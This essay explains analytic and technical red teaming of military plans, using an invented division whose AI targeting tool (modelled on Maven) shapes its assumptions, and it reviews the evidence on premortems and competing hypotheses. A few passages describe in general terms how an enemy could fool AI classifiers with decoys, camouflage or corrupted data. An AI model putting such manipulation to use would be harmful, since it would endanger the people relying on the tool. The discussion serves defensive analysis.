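# Analytic red teaming of military plans and technical red teaming of military systems

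## What the two kinds of red team are and what they test

A red team is a group that an organisation sets to work against itself to find faults before an opponent does. Armed forces use the name for two different practices. An analytic red team examines a plan by questioning its assumptions, its reasoning and the alternatives that the planners set aside, and then tells the commander whether the plan is well reasoned. A technical red team attacks a real system, such as a computer network, a weapon's software or an AI model, to find out whether an enemy could break it. Commanders now use software with AI to plan operations and select targets, and a plan that depends on such software can fail because it is poorly reasoned or because an enemy breaks the software.

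### Auditing a plan and attacking a system

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines an analytic red team as one that subjects an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge". American joint doctrine of 2016 is similar. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted such teams to help a staff challenge its assumptions, resist groupthink and look at a problem from other points of view. They also wanted the team to be organisationally, physically and intellectually separate from the intelligence staff, and to send its products through a separate chain of approval. Otherwise the same institutional pressures would shape what both groups wrote.

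Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, calls analytic red teaming an internal audit of thought. Gerber, a researcher at RAND, served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. The team looked for biases, blind spots and, above all, unexamined assumptions. For example, the command's plans for Afghanistan assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended. The red team tested this assumption by argument, since an attack on the command's computers could not have tested it, and judged that the Afghan forces might not be able to do this.

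Technical red teams test systems by attacking them. *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), a US Department of Defense instruction on the teams that attack the Pentagon's own networks and systems, gives the fullest official description of such a team. The team emulates a potential adversary's methods, exploits the weaknesses it finds and shows how the damage would affect operations. The National Security Agency must certify the team, US Cyber Command must accredit it, and an official responsible for the system must authorise access for each event. At the end, the team reports the vulnerabilities, the methods it used and any effect it achieved on the mission. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is extending this kind of work to AI models through its SABER programme.

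People regularly confuse both kinds of red team with a red cell, whose members adopt the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary and make that adversary's moves in a wargame. The confusion also appears in official doctrine. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) found that the US Air Force's main publication on operations gives red teams two paragraphs and describes them as representing the enemy. Technical red teams also overlap with red cells, since one of the three roles that the US Department of Defense assigns to its cyber red teams is to act as the hostile force in an exercise.

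Gerber argues that a wargame tests a plan against what an adversary might do, and so exposes flaws in execution. A plan can do well in a wargame even if it assumes something false about supplies, an ally's strength or what politicians will permit.

### Plans, courses of action and AI decision support

The red team here tests a concept of operations. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines this as a clear and concise statement of the course of action that a commander has chosen for a mission. A course of action is one option for carrying out the mission, from which planners can develop a detailed plan. The staff develops several, analyses them (often with a wargame), and compares them before the commander picks one. In a slightly broader sense, a concept of operations describes how a force intends to use its people, units and tools to accomplish a mission.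 These tools increasingly include AI decision support, which is software that uses AI to sort information, rank targets or propose actions for a human to approve.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no single clean definition of such systems in the literature and offered six functions instead. The software

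- ingests data of many kinds into one store that it keeps up to date;
- generates information to suit each user's job;
- enables users to build their own displays and reports;
- automates steps in carrying out a decision;
- shares its store with other authorised users;
- interfaces directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to retype data.

Automation and direct interfaces deserve particular attention when testers look for faults. Once an officer approves a target, the software can send the target data and the order to fire straight to an artillery unit. An error in the incoming data may therefore go through only one human check before the unit fires.

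The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how it works. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. When the user selects a target, the system shows nearby aircraft and other weapons and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now let users ask the system questions in ordinary English and can help them develop courses of action.

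"Course of action" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. When the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that Maven goes from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action", he was talking about choosing the unit, munition and direction of attack for a strike on a single target. NATO's planners use the phrase to mean an option for the whole mission. A tool might be very good at planning a single strike but poor at planning a mission.

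American use of Maven has grown quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025, and notes that the Pentagon decided in March to make it a permanent budgeted programme. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day; one strike on the first day destroyed a primary school in Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. Some observers doubt that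 both can remain true for long. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that human approval could become "a mere formality".

The best-known figure about Maven, in the version that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give, is that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison goes back to Probasco (2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had matched the performance of the 2003 cell for urgent targets. That earlier cell could draw on more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history. The corps matched it in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live rounds at practice targets. (CSIS dates the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, not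 to 2022.) The figure is therefore good evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour, but much weaker evidence about how often such a small cell would choose the wrong building in a war.

Much of the work Maven saves is gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Most of that gathering was drudgery, but people who assemble reports by hand sometimes notice that two of them disagree. One risk of these systems that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list is that staff will check less because they believe the software has already done so. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour or judgment, but the main measure it offers is the comparison of staff numbers, which does not show whether rigour or judgment suffered.

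### An invented division headquarters

Suppose an army division, a formation of 10,000 soldiers or more, must stop an enemy force from crossing a river. Its headquarters has an AI tool that merges reports from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals, nominates 1,000 targets a day, and drafts courses of action for the staff. Twenty reviewers check the nominations before anyone fires.

Each reviewer has to judge 50 nominations a day, which leaves about 14 minutes for each in a 12-hour shift without a break. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope for a much faster pace of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, each to strike or dismiss a target. The same 20 people would then have 72 seconds for each decision.

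The division's concept of operations is to find and strike enemy forces faster than they can gather at the river, so that too few arrive to cross it. The concept depends on at least five claims.

1. The data are current.
2. The model classifies what it sees correctly.
3. The reviewers catch the model's errors.
4. The enemy cannot manipulate the tool.
5. Striking these targets serves the mission.

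Stale data are an old problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how it arises in air planning, where staffs often work from separate copies of the same spreadsheet. If one headquarters moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, another using last night's copy may still attack it. A shared system removes the separate copies, but it will still lack any report that a unit never wrote, and it will spread an outdated entry to everyone at once.

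Classifiers fail most readily when their inputs differ from their training data. A model trained to find tanks in pictures of European winters may do badly in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may do badly with blurred ones. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw a mild case of this when a change in the weather reduced an algorithm's performance, and the developers adjusted it. Users may get no warning of such failures, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

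The reviewers are there to catch such mistakes, but they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. In a hypothetical case, if the tool makes 1,000 nominations a day and 95 percent are right, 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch four in five of those errors still let ten through every day. They also see only what the tool nominates, so they never review an enemy unit that it misses.

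An enemy can make these numbers worse by using decoys, using camouflage that confuses the model, or corrupting the data it relies on. If such efforts raised the share of wrong nominations from 5 to 20 percent, the reviewers would face 200 false targets a day and, at the same rate of detection, would miss 40. The claims are therefore not independent. A review process that looks adequate in peacetime trials may be inadequate when an enemy tries to overwhelm it.

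The plan may still fail even if the data are fresh, the model is accurate, the reviewers are alert and the enemy cannot interfere. A model finds what its developers trained it to find, which may be trucks and guns, while the crossing depends on a few bridging units that the enemy keeps hidden until the last night. The division could then strike 1,000 real military targets a day and still fail to hold the river. The courses of action that the tool drafts might not expose the mistake, because they would start from the same picture of the enemy.

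A real division would have trouble finding people to look into this. The Army stopped funding its red-team school at Fort Leavenworth in 2021, and Oren reports that divisions and the units below them lack trained red-team members. A search of the Army's personnel system in September 2024 found 235 red-team positions in the whole force, including the reserves. Technical red teams are better established institutionally, but they too are probably in short supply, since the US Department of Defense requires its components to report unmet requests for cyber red teams each year.

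The commander has few teams to call on and has to decide what to ask of each. A red team can show that a claim is false while there is still time to change the plan, but neither kind can certify that the concept will work. A technical team's failure to break in shows only that one group with limited time and tools did not succeed, and an analytic team may miss a flaw in an argument. The division therefore has to work out which of its five claims each kind of team could prove false.

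## How an analytic red team works through a plan

An analytic red team works mostly by reading the plan, interviewing the people who wrote it, and testing it through structured discussion exercises that need little more than index cards and a few hours. Two manuals describe these exercises step by step: the *Red Team Handbook* (version 9) from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), the US Army's former red-team school at Fort Leavenworth, and the handbook that the UK Ministry of Defence published in June 2021. Both borrow heavily from intelligence analysts, who developed several of the exercises to avoid settling too early on one explanation.

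### The request and the team

The work starts when a commander or another senior official, whom the ministry calls the sponsor, asks for it. The sponsor sets the question, decides how much of the plan the team may examine and gives the team the authority to do so. In the invented division, a good question would be "What must be true for this plan to stop the crossing, and how sure are we of each point?", because the team could answer it point by point. "Is this a good plan?" would be a poor one, because almost any answer would fit it. The sponsor also has to be willing to hear the answer. The ministry warns that an unscrupulous sponsor may use a red team to do "hatchet jobs".

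The ministry considers four to eight people the best size for a team, and six ideal. Smaller teams have less variety, and in larger ones each member contributes less. Some members should know the subject well, and others should be good analysts who don't know it at all. For the river plan, the team might include an artillery officer, an intelligence analyst, someone who understands how the AI tool merges its data, and three outsiders. Oren suggests looking among reservists, whose civilian careers can give them a different view of a problem.

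The team needs to see the plan while the staff can still change it, and the planners may resent this. Armed Forces Journal's *A Better Way to Use Red Teams* describes an illustrative headquarters, "Arctic Command", whose red team reports directly to the chief of staff, a one-star general who protects it from the rest of the staff. Protection helps, but there is still a trade-off in how closely the team works with the planners. Members who join the planning team hear about assumptions early but may gradually come to share them, while those who work separately keep their distance but may see the plan only when it is nearly finished. For large plans, UFMCS offers a compromise in which the staff carries on planning while the red team examines the same tasks in parallel. The staff still has to write the plan, since TRADOC's *Red Teaming* (2019), a publication of the Army's Training and Doctrine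 Command, states that red teams neither replace nor duplicate the staff.

American joint doctrine encourages commanders to use such teams. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 in May 2016. According to Inside Defense, it offers guidance on using a command's red team in joint planning, analysis and decision-making. Joint Publication 5-0, the main American publication on joint planning, recommends independent review by red teams in both its main text and an appendix, according to Gerber. Gerber wants to go further and require an audit of assumptions every time a staff reviews a plan.

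Doctrine tends to bring in the red team at the wargame. *Forgotten ADF Red Teaming and Alternative Analysis*, published on the Australian defence website The Forge, notes that American, British and NATO doctrine all promote red teaming at course-of-action analysis, the step that contains the wargame, while Australian doctrine leaves it out. The US Army's planning manual mentions red teaming ten times, by Oren's count, in more than 400 pages. In the manual, the red team helps frame the problem and then has a role in the wargame.

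The wargame is rather late to start red teaming, because by then every course of action may rest on the same mistaken assumption. Oren therefore wants red-team techniques at every step, and The Forge's *JMAP and Avoiding Groupthink* argues for using them when planners make assumptions, confirm facts and draft courses of action. Oren concedes that the exercises can lengthen planning. Gerber answers this concern by arguing that the alternative is to discover the mistake during the operation, when it may take months or years to correct.

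### Restating the problem and listing the assumptions

A team that starts early begins by restating the problem. UFMCS suggests paraphrasing it, reversing it, broadening it, shifting its focus, or asking "why?" several times. The purpose is to catch a problem statement that already contains a solution. In one of the school's examples, a headquarters asks how to persuade its superiors to provide more staff and equipment, which assumes that more staff and equipment would help.

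The division's staff has done something similar by asking how to strike enemy forces faster than they can gather at the river, which assumes that faster strikes are the answer. A broader question, "How do we keep the enemy from getting across?", would bring in minefields, troops on the likely landing sites and attacks on bridging equipment. From the enemy's side, the question becomes "How would we cross this river against a defender who hunts trucks and guns?" An obvious answer is to show the defender plenty of trucks and guns and hide the bridges. The exercise takes perhaps an hour and produces a problem statement that the commander can accept or reject.

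The team then lists what the plan assumes. UFMCS counts something as an assumption only if the planners cannot go on without it and it is likely to be true. In the key assumptions check, the team starts from a written statement of the plan's logic and writes down every premise, stated or unstated, that the logic needs. It asks whether each premise must be true and whether it would stay true under all conditions, then keeps only those the plan would fail without. For each remaining premise, it records how confident people are in it and why, what could undermine it, whether it used to be true and no longer is, and how the plan would change if it proved false.

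Unstated premises are hard to find because people seldom notice what they take for granted. According to the ministry's handbook, words such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown" often signal an assumption, so a team can highlight them in the document.

Finally, UFMCS has the team number the assumptions, draw each one as a circle and connect any two where one influences the other or depends on it being true. The team questions the assumption with the most connections first. The check therefore produces a short list of assumptions in the order somebody should investigate them.

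The quality of this list depends on whether people speak up. A junior analyst may know that last week's reports from one sensor were poor but keep quiet because a colonel has just praised it. The ministry cites experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which subjects had to say which of three lines matched another in length while the rest of the panel deliberately gave wrong answers. Although the right answer was obvious, three quarters of the subjects went along with the panel at least once in 12 tries.

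Both manuals therefore include discussion methods that reduce the influence of rank. The simplest is the ministry's rule that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and that senior people speak last. In a UFMCS exercise called "5 Will Get You 25", each person anonymously answers a question such as "What is the biggest threat to this plan?" on a card. The facilitator shuffles the cards and deals them out, and each person scores the card in hand from 1 to 5 without looking at earlier scores. After five rounds every card has a total of up to 25, and the group discusses the three to five highest. Dot voting serves the same purpose for a longer list. With 12 options on the board, each person might get seven votes to distribute. Anonymous scoring still measures only the group's opinion, so a correct idea that occurred to only one person can score badly.

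### Eight assumptions at the river

Suppose that the division's red team has cut its list to eight assumptions.

| Assumption | Where the staff got it |
|---|---|
| The enemy will cross at the northern bend | AI tool |
| The force gathering there is the enemy's main body | AI tool |
| The enemy's bridging units are two days from the river | AI tool |
| Strikes have destroyed a third of the enemy's artillery | AI tool |
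| No large force is hiding in the southern woods | AI tool |
| The division has ammunition for five days of strikes | Supply staff |
| The neighbouring division will hold its own bank | Liaison officer |
| Higher command will allow strikes on the far bank | Written orders |

UFMCS has an exercise for putting numbers on such a list, which it calls assumption sensitivity analysis. Everyone writes down, anonymously, a percentage for how likely each assumption is to be true. The facilitator averages the answers for each assumption and multiplies the averages together. In the school's own example, six assumptions with averages between 75 and 93 percent give a product of 36 percent. (The handbook labels this figure in one place as the chance that at least one assumption is false. It is the chance that all six are true, so the chance that at least one is false is 64 percent.)

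If the division's staff think each of their eight assumptions is 90 percent likely, the sum is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The odds are slightly against all eight assumptions in the plan being true together, even though the staff feel sure of each one. If the planners can simplify the plan so that it no longer needs one of them, the chance that all the others are true rises to 48 percent.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the assumptions are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the staff's estimates for the others. UFMCS does not mention this condition. If the staff know only that each of the eight assumptions is 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20 percent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 percent, if they either all hold or all fail.

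The division's assumptions are clearly not independent, since five of them come from the same AI tool. If the tool has merged its reports wrongly, or if the enemy has fooled it, several of the five are likely to be wrong at once. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the tool's picture of the battlefield is sound. When it is sound, each of the five assumptions has a 95 percent chance of being true, and when it is not, each has only a 45 percent chance. Averaged over both cases, each assumption is still 90 percent likely, exactly as before. The chance that all eight hold is now

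(0.9 × 0.95⁵ + 0.1 × 0.45⁵) × 0.9³ ≈ 0.51.

So the shared source improves the odds that everything goes right, from 43 to 51 percent. But it also makes several failures at once more likely. If the five were independent, the chance that three or more of them were false would be 0.9 percent. With the shared source it is 6 percent, so a staff that has prepared for one thing to go wrong may face three.

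This changes how the staff should react when an assumption proves false. Suppose a patrol finds that the enemy's bridging units are already at the river. If the assumptions were independent, the staff would have reason to replan that part of the operation, but their confidence in each of the other four assumptions would stay at 90 percent. In the model with a shared source, that confidence should drop to about 68 percent, because the most likely explanation for the error is that the tool is wrong about the whole situation. The staff should recheck all four without using the tool, for example by sending a patrol to the southern woods or having an analyst watch the raw drone video. For the same reason, a backup plan that relies on the tool gives little protection.

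It also changes what belongs on the list. The division's planners never wrote down "the tool's picture is sound", because they read the picture and went straight on to considering the enemy. UFMCS's diagram of connections can only link assumptions that someone has written down. Once the team adds this one, it has links to five others and moves to the top of the list. The team can find the same weakness with String of Pearls, another of the school's exercises. The team lists the plan's major tasks, notes what each one assumes and depends on, and counts how often each item recurs. In the school's example, one dependency turns up in 15 of 20 tasks, and the AI tool would probably come close to that in the division's plan. UFMCS points out that the counts are unweighted, so an item that appears only once may still be the most dangerous.

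The display makes the shared source easy to overlook. Under the British handbook, a formal red team checks whether the planners' sources are varied enough or come from a limited number. A display that merges so many sensors seems to pass easily, even though one error in the merging would reach everyone who looks at it. Anonymous cards do not help much, because averaging 20 people's estimates reduces the effect of individual misjudgments but not of an error that all 20 took from the same display.

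### Looking for failure and for other explanations

Once the team has ranked the assumptions by priority, it looks for ways the plan could fail and for other readings of the evidence. The quickest way to start is a premortem. UFMCS, which credits the psychologist Gary Klein with the idea, recommends holding it just before the wargame. The facilitator tells everyone that the plan has failed. Each person spends several minutes alone writing down why, and then they take turns giving one reason each until nobody has any left. No one may criticise a reason at this stage, even by rolling their eyes. The group then revisits the plan and assigns each cause of failure to someone, who has to propose a change.

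The ministry's version then traces each failure back to a decision. The group picks the immediate causes and asks what would have caused each one, then what would have caused that, and so on until it reaches a choice that the commander controls. At the river, the group might reason that the enemy crossed at night because the bridging units survived. They survived because nobody struck them, and nobody struck them because the tool never nominated them. The tool never nominated them because the staff had not made bridging equipment a priority when they set it up. The division can change that today by adding bridging equipment to the priorities and, in case the model cannot recognise it under trees, sending people to look.

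Devil's advocacy is narrower and more adversarial. The advocate takes a single view that the staff hold strongly and builds the best possible case for the opposite. This involves going back over the staff's evidence, particularly anything they dismissed, and looking for new evidence against their view. If the staff are sure that the main attack will come at the northern bend, the advocate has to argue that it will come in the south. The ministry advises rotating the role so that the same person isn't always the pessimist. It also warns that a half-hearted exercise can be worse than none, because the planners come away believing that their plan has survived a test.

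If there are more than two explanations, the team can use the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. The team lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. It then tries to eliminate explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. In UFMCS's scoring, consistent evidence scores 0 and inconsistent evidence scores -1. The team multiplies this by two more scores, each from 0 to 2, for the evidence's credibility and relevance. A very small table for the river might look like this.

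| Evidence | Weight | Crossing in the north | Feint in the north, crossing in the south | No crossing this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool counts 300 vehicles at the northern bend | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Intercepted signals order bridging units south | 4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | −4 | 0 | −6 |

A real attack in the north and a good feint would both put vehicles there, so the 300 vehicles don't help distinguish the two, even though they are the most striking thing on the map. The intercepted order does help, and the evidence as a whole counts least against the southern crossing.

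The scoring has the same weakness as the multiplication of assumptions, because it treats every row as separate evidence. Suppose the staff add three more reports from the tool: no vehicles in the southern woods, no fresh tracks there and no unusual heat. Each has a weight of 2 and counts against a southern crossing, whose score falls to −6. The northern crossing, still at −4, now ranks first. But all three reports may reflect the single fact that the tool cannot see through the trees. If the team counts them as one report, the southern crossing scores −2 and stays ahead. UFMCS's table has a column for the source of each item, so a careful team can notice the repetition, but the arithmetic does not correct for it.

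To check for deception, the team can use a UFMCS checklist that covers the enemy's motive, opportunity and means to deceive, its past use of deception, how well the evidence stands up against other sources, and how easily someone could manipulate those sources. If the answers suggest deception, the team adds a column for the explanation "the enemy wants us to see this" and scores it with the others.

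To judge what an enemy might want the division to see, the team has to look at the situation from the enemy's side. UFMCS's exercise "4 Ways of Seeing" divides a page into four boxes: how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. The team fills in each box from research and looks for mismatches. The ministry's handbook gives a historical example of a mismatch. In 1941 American leaders knew from intelligence reports that Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, and concluded that Japan would not attack. But Japan's leaders believed the United States would soon negotiate after a blow against its fleet, so they did not expect a long war. At the river the most useful box is how the enemy sees the division, because a force that knows drones are watching it will probably behave differently.

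When these exercises can't resolve some uncertainties, the team can write alternative futures. It picks the two most important uncertainties and combines two outcomes of each to get four futures. For the division, the uncertainties might be whether the AI tool keeps working and whether the enemy crosses early or late. The staff's plan covers the two futures in which the tool works. If the tool fails and the enemy crosses late, the division may have time to go back to older methods. It has no plan for a tool failure combined with an early crossing, and the team can recommend that the staff write one. The team also lists signs that would show which future is developing, such as a sudden fall in the share of nominations that patrols can confirm.

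### Reporting to the commander

The team reports in writing, in a briefing or both, and normally shares its findings with the planners as well as the sponsor. The ministry asks for conclusions that are fair, constructive and impersonal but don't soften hard truths. The report on the river plan might fit on a page. Five of the eight key assumptions depend on one tool, and nobody has independently checked its picture. The evidence fits a southern crossing at least as well as a northern one. The plan has no branch for losing the tool. The team would put a remedy beside each finding, with the name of the officer responsible for it.

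The commander can ignore the red team's work. Gerber's team at Central Command saw planners accept its points but still struggle to use them. Gerber would require the staff to present a red team's findings to the commander and to record why they set any aside. Someone could then check that record after the operation.

### Quick checks, formal teams and the people to run them

Earlier editions of the British handbook were about independent red teams. The third edition puts a "red team mindset" ahead of formal teams, on the grounds that such teams take time to assemble, staffs often cannot spare the people, and events may move too fast for them. The mindset is a habit of using short exercises in everyday work. The handbook lists ten common problems, such as overconfidence or deference to a senior officer, and matches each with a quick remedy.

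The two approaches treat assumptions differently. In the quick check, a planner asks how valid an assumption is and what would happen if it were false. In the formal review, reviewers ask eight questions, including what evidence supports the assumption, whether it is sensitive to time and under what circumstances it might fail. They then rate the assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. A planner can do the quick check alone in minutes, but the formal exercises can take several hours each, and the ministry thinks a separate team does them best.

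Quick checks are much better than nothing for the division, and a staff under pressure might actually do them. But planners who check their own plan lack distance from it, because they have read the same screen and sat through the same meetings that produced it. The ministry admits that playing devil's advocate against one's own plan is difficult. The staff could reasonably run quick checks each day and call in a formal team when the commander is about to choose a course of action or when the staff come to depend on a new tool. In 2021 the British government announced an Office for Net Assessment and Challenge to question the ministry's thinking from inside.

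American forces built up a body of trained specialists and then lost much of it. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders reviewed planning failures such as overestimating the Iraqi security forces and not foreseeing that a purge of Saddam Hussein's party could feed an insurgency. The Army responded by founding the school at Fort Leavenworth, in 2004 according to Gerber and Oren, or in 2005 according to the school's handbook. Its students learned the exercises described above, and graduates received a code in their personnel records so that commands could find them. Gerber writes that many combatant commands had adopted similar methods within a decade.

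When the school's funding ended in October 2021, the Army moved the $2.5 million to other priorities, according to Oren. This was a small sum for a school that reported having more than 20 staff, who taught the courses and wrote the handbook. The Army named no successor, and the remaining teaching is spread across other schools and online modules. Many commands kept their red cells but disbanded their standing analytic red teams.

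### What the method takes for granted

All of these exercises rely on somebody in the room knowing whether an assumption is true, or being able to find out by asking. This is reasonable for some of the division's assumptions. The supply officer can count the ammunition, and a call to higher command will settle whether the division may strike the far bank. For other assumptions, nobody knows the answer yet, but a patrol could find out.

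The AI tool's reliability is different because the red team can question it but can't measure it. The team can ask how confident the staff are, what evidence they have, and when the tool might fail. It may find that the only evidence is a figure from the developer's own trials, in another season and on other terrain, and it can then rate the assumption as unsupported. This finding is valuable and might be enough to make the commander send out more patrols, but the team has no better figure to offer. If its six members vote anonymously that the tool is 90 percent reliable, the vote measures only their own confidence.

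Measuring the tool's accuracy would require checking a sample of its nominations against what was on the ground. If 380 of 400 nominations proved correct, the true rate would probably lie within about two percentage points of 95 percent. That figure would apply only to similar weather, terrain and targets, and only while the enemy did not interfere with the tool. Someone would have to attack the tool to find out how far an enemy could lower its accuracy.

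## Whether an analytic red team changes decisions

The division's red team can be right about the AI tool without affecting what happens at the river. Its report helps only if the team finds a real flaw, the commander hears about it, and the staff changes the plan. If each step succeeds half the time, given that the one before it did, only one flaw in eight leads to a change. Finding every flaw would raise this to one in four. Sending every finding to the commander would do the same and is probably much easier. Researchers have mostly tested whether a technique helps people find flaws or makes them less confident, and have seldom checked whether anyone then changed the plan.

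### Finding real flaws

The best evidence on finding flaws concerns the premortem. Collins's *The premortem* describes an experiment in which Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed more effective changes to the plan.

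The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against what had gone wrong. The premortem teams were better at finding the rare, serious problems that the original project had missed. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the same comparison, that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

A better-known figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it. Klein later described this as a 30 percent gain in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out that the experiment counted the reasons and did not assess their quality.

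Organisations that use premortems also speak well of them. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 real premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that the premortems had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks.

The analysis of competing hypotheses has done worse. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to two groups. One group had half a day's training in the method and used it, while the other worked however it liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as the language he spoke. He was most likely to be from the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

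| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The totals vary because some untrained analysts did not write down enough to score. The trained group's lead of three percentage points in choosing the right tribe is well within chance, but with groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a gain of nearly 30 points to a loss of more than 20. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared the two groups' probabilities and found that the trained analysts' were less coherent and marginally less accurate.

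Part of the problem is that the method has no step for how likely each explanation was before the evidence arrived. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies that starting probability by the strength of the evidence. The Conda were 30 percent of the population and another tribe, the Acanda, were 5 percent. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its population share gives the relative strength of the clues:

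Conda: 0.46 / 0.30 ≈ 1.5

Acanda: 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6

The clues fit the two tribes about equally well, and only the population shares make one more likely than the other. The division's table of explanations for the vehicles at the northern bend also leaves out prior likelihoods. It starts every explanation at zero, even if the terrain makes a northern crossing far more likely than a southern one.

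Only five of the 25 analysts judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as the training required. Most weighed evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible. Supporters of the method think it helps groups see where they disagree, but this trial tested only individuals. Dhami and colleagues note that there is little evidence for this group benefit either.

Evidence from real headquarters is mostly anecdotal. In 2013, Gerber's red team at Central Command doubted the Afghan forces and challenged the assumption that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The team was plainly right about Syria, where Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Its doubts about the Afghan forces took longer to prove right, because the Taliban didn't take Kabul until August 2021, more than six years after the international mission ended. Both were good calls on important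 questions, but a former member of the team chose them as examples, so they don't show how often the team challenged a sound assumption.

### Getting people to listen

Once a red team has found a flaw, someone has to make the case that the plan is flawed. The oldest research on making such a case concerns devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that groups that heard a devil's advocate also made better judgments than groups that got expert advice and no challenge.

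Assigning someone to play devil's advocate may be much worse than real disagreement. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The real participants all favoured a low sum. In some groups, an apparent member argued for a high sum, seemingly either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the messages in advance, so the arguments were identical. People who faced the seemingly sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending the view they already held.

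One possible explanation was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) with groups that discussed a management problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. The third devil's advocate made the same arguments as the sincere dissenter and was known to believe them, but being asked to make them was enough to remove the benefit.

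This finding is a problem for red teams because their job is to disagree, so planners can discount their criticism on the grounds that they would have criticised any plan. It also counts against the British advice to rotate the devil's advocate, because rotation will usually give the role to someone who doesn't believe the argument. The division would do better to find an officer who already suspects a southern crossing and have that officer make the case. De Dreu and Weingart cite a supporting experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began. However, Nemeth's advocates worked from a script, while a real red team can bring new evidence, such as an intercept or a patrol report, which should carry some weight whoever presents it.

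Premortems affect people's confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. A drop in confidence is useful if the staff are overconfident, as military planners often are, but it doesn't show that they have found the right flaw. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. They may have improved the plan, or only felt better for having worked on it.

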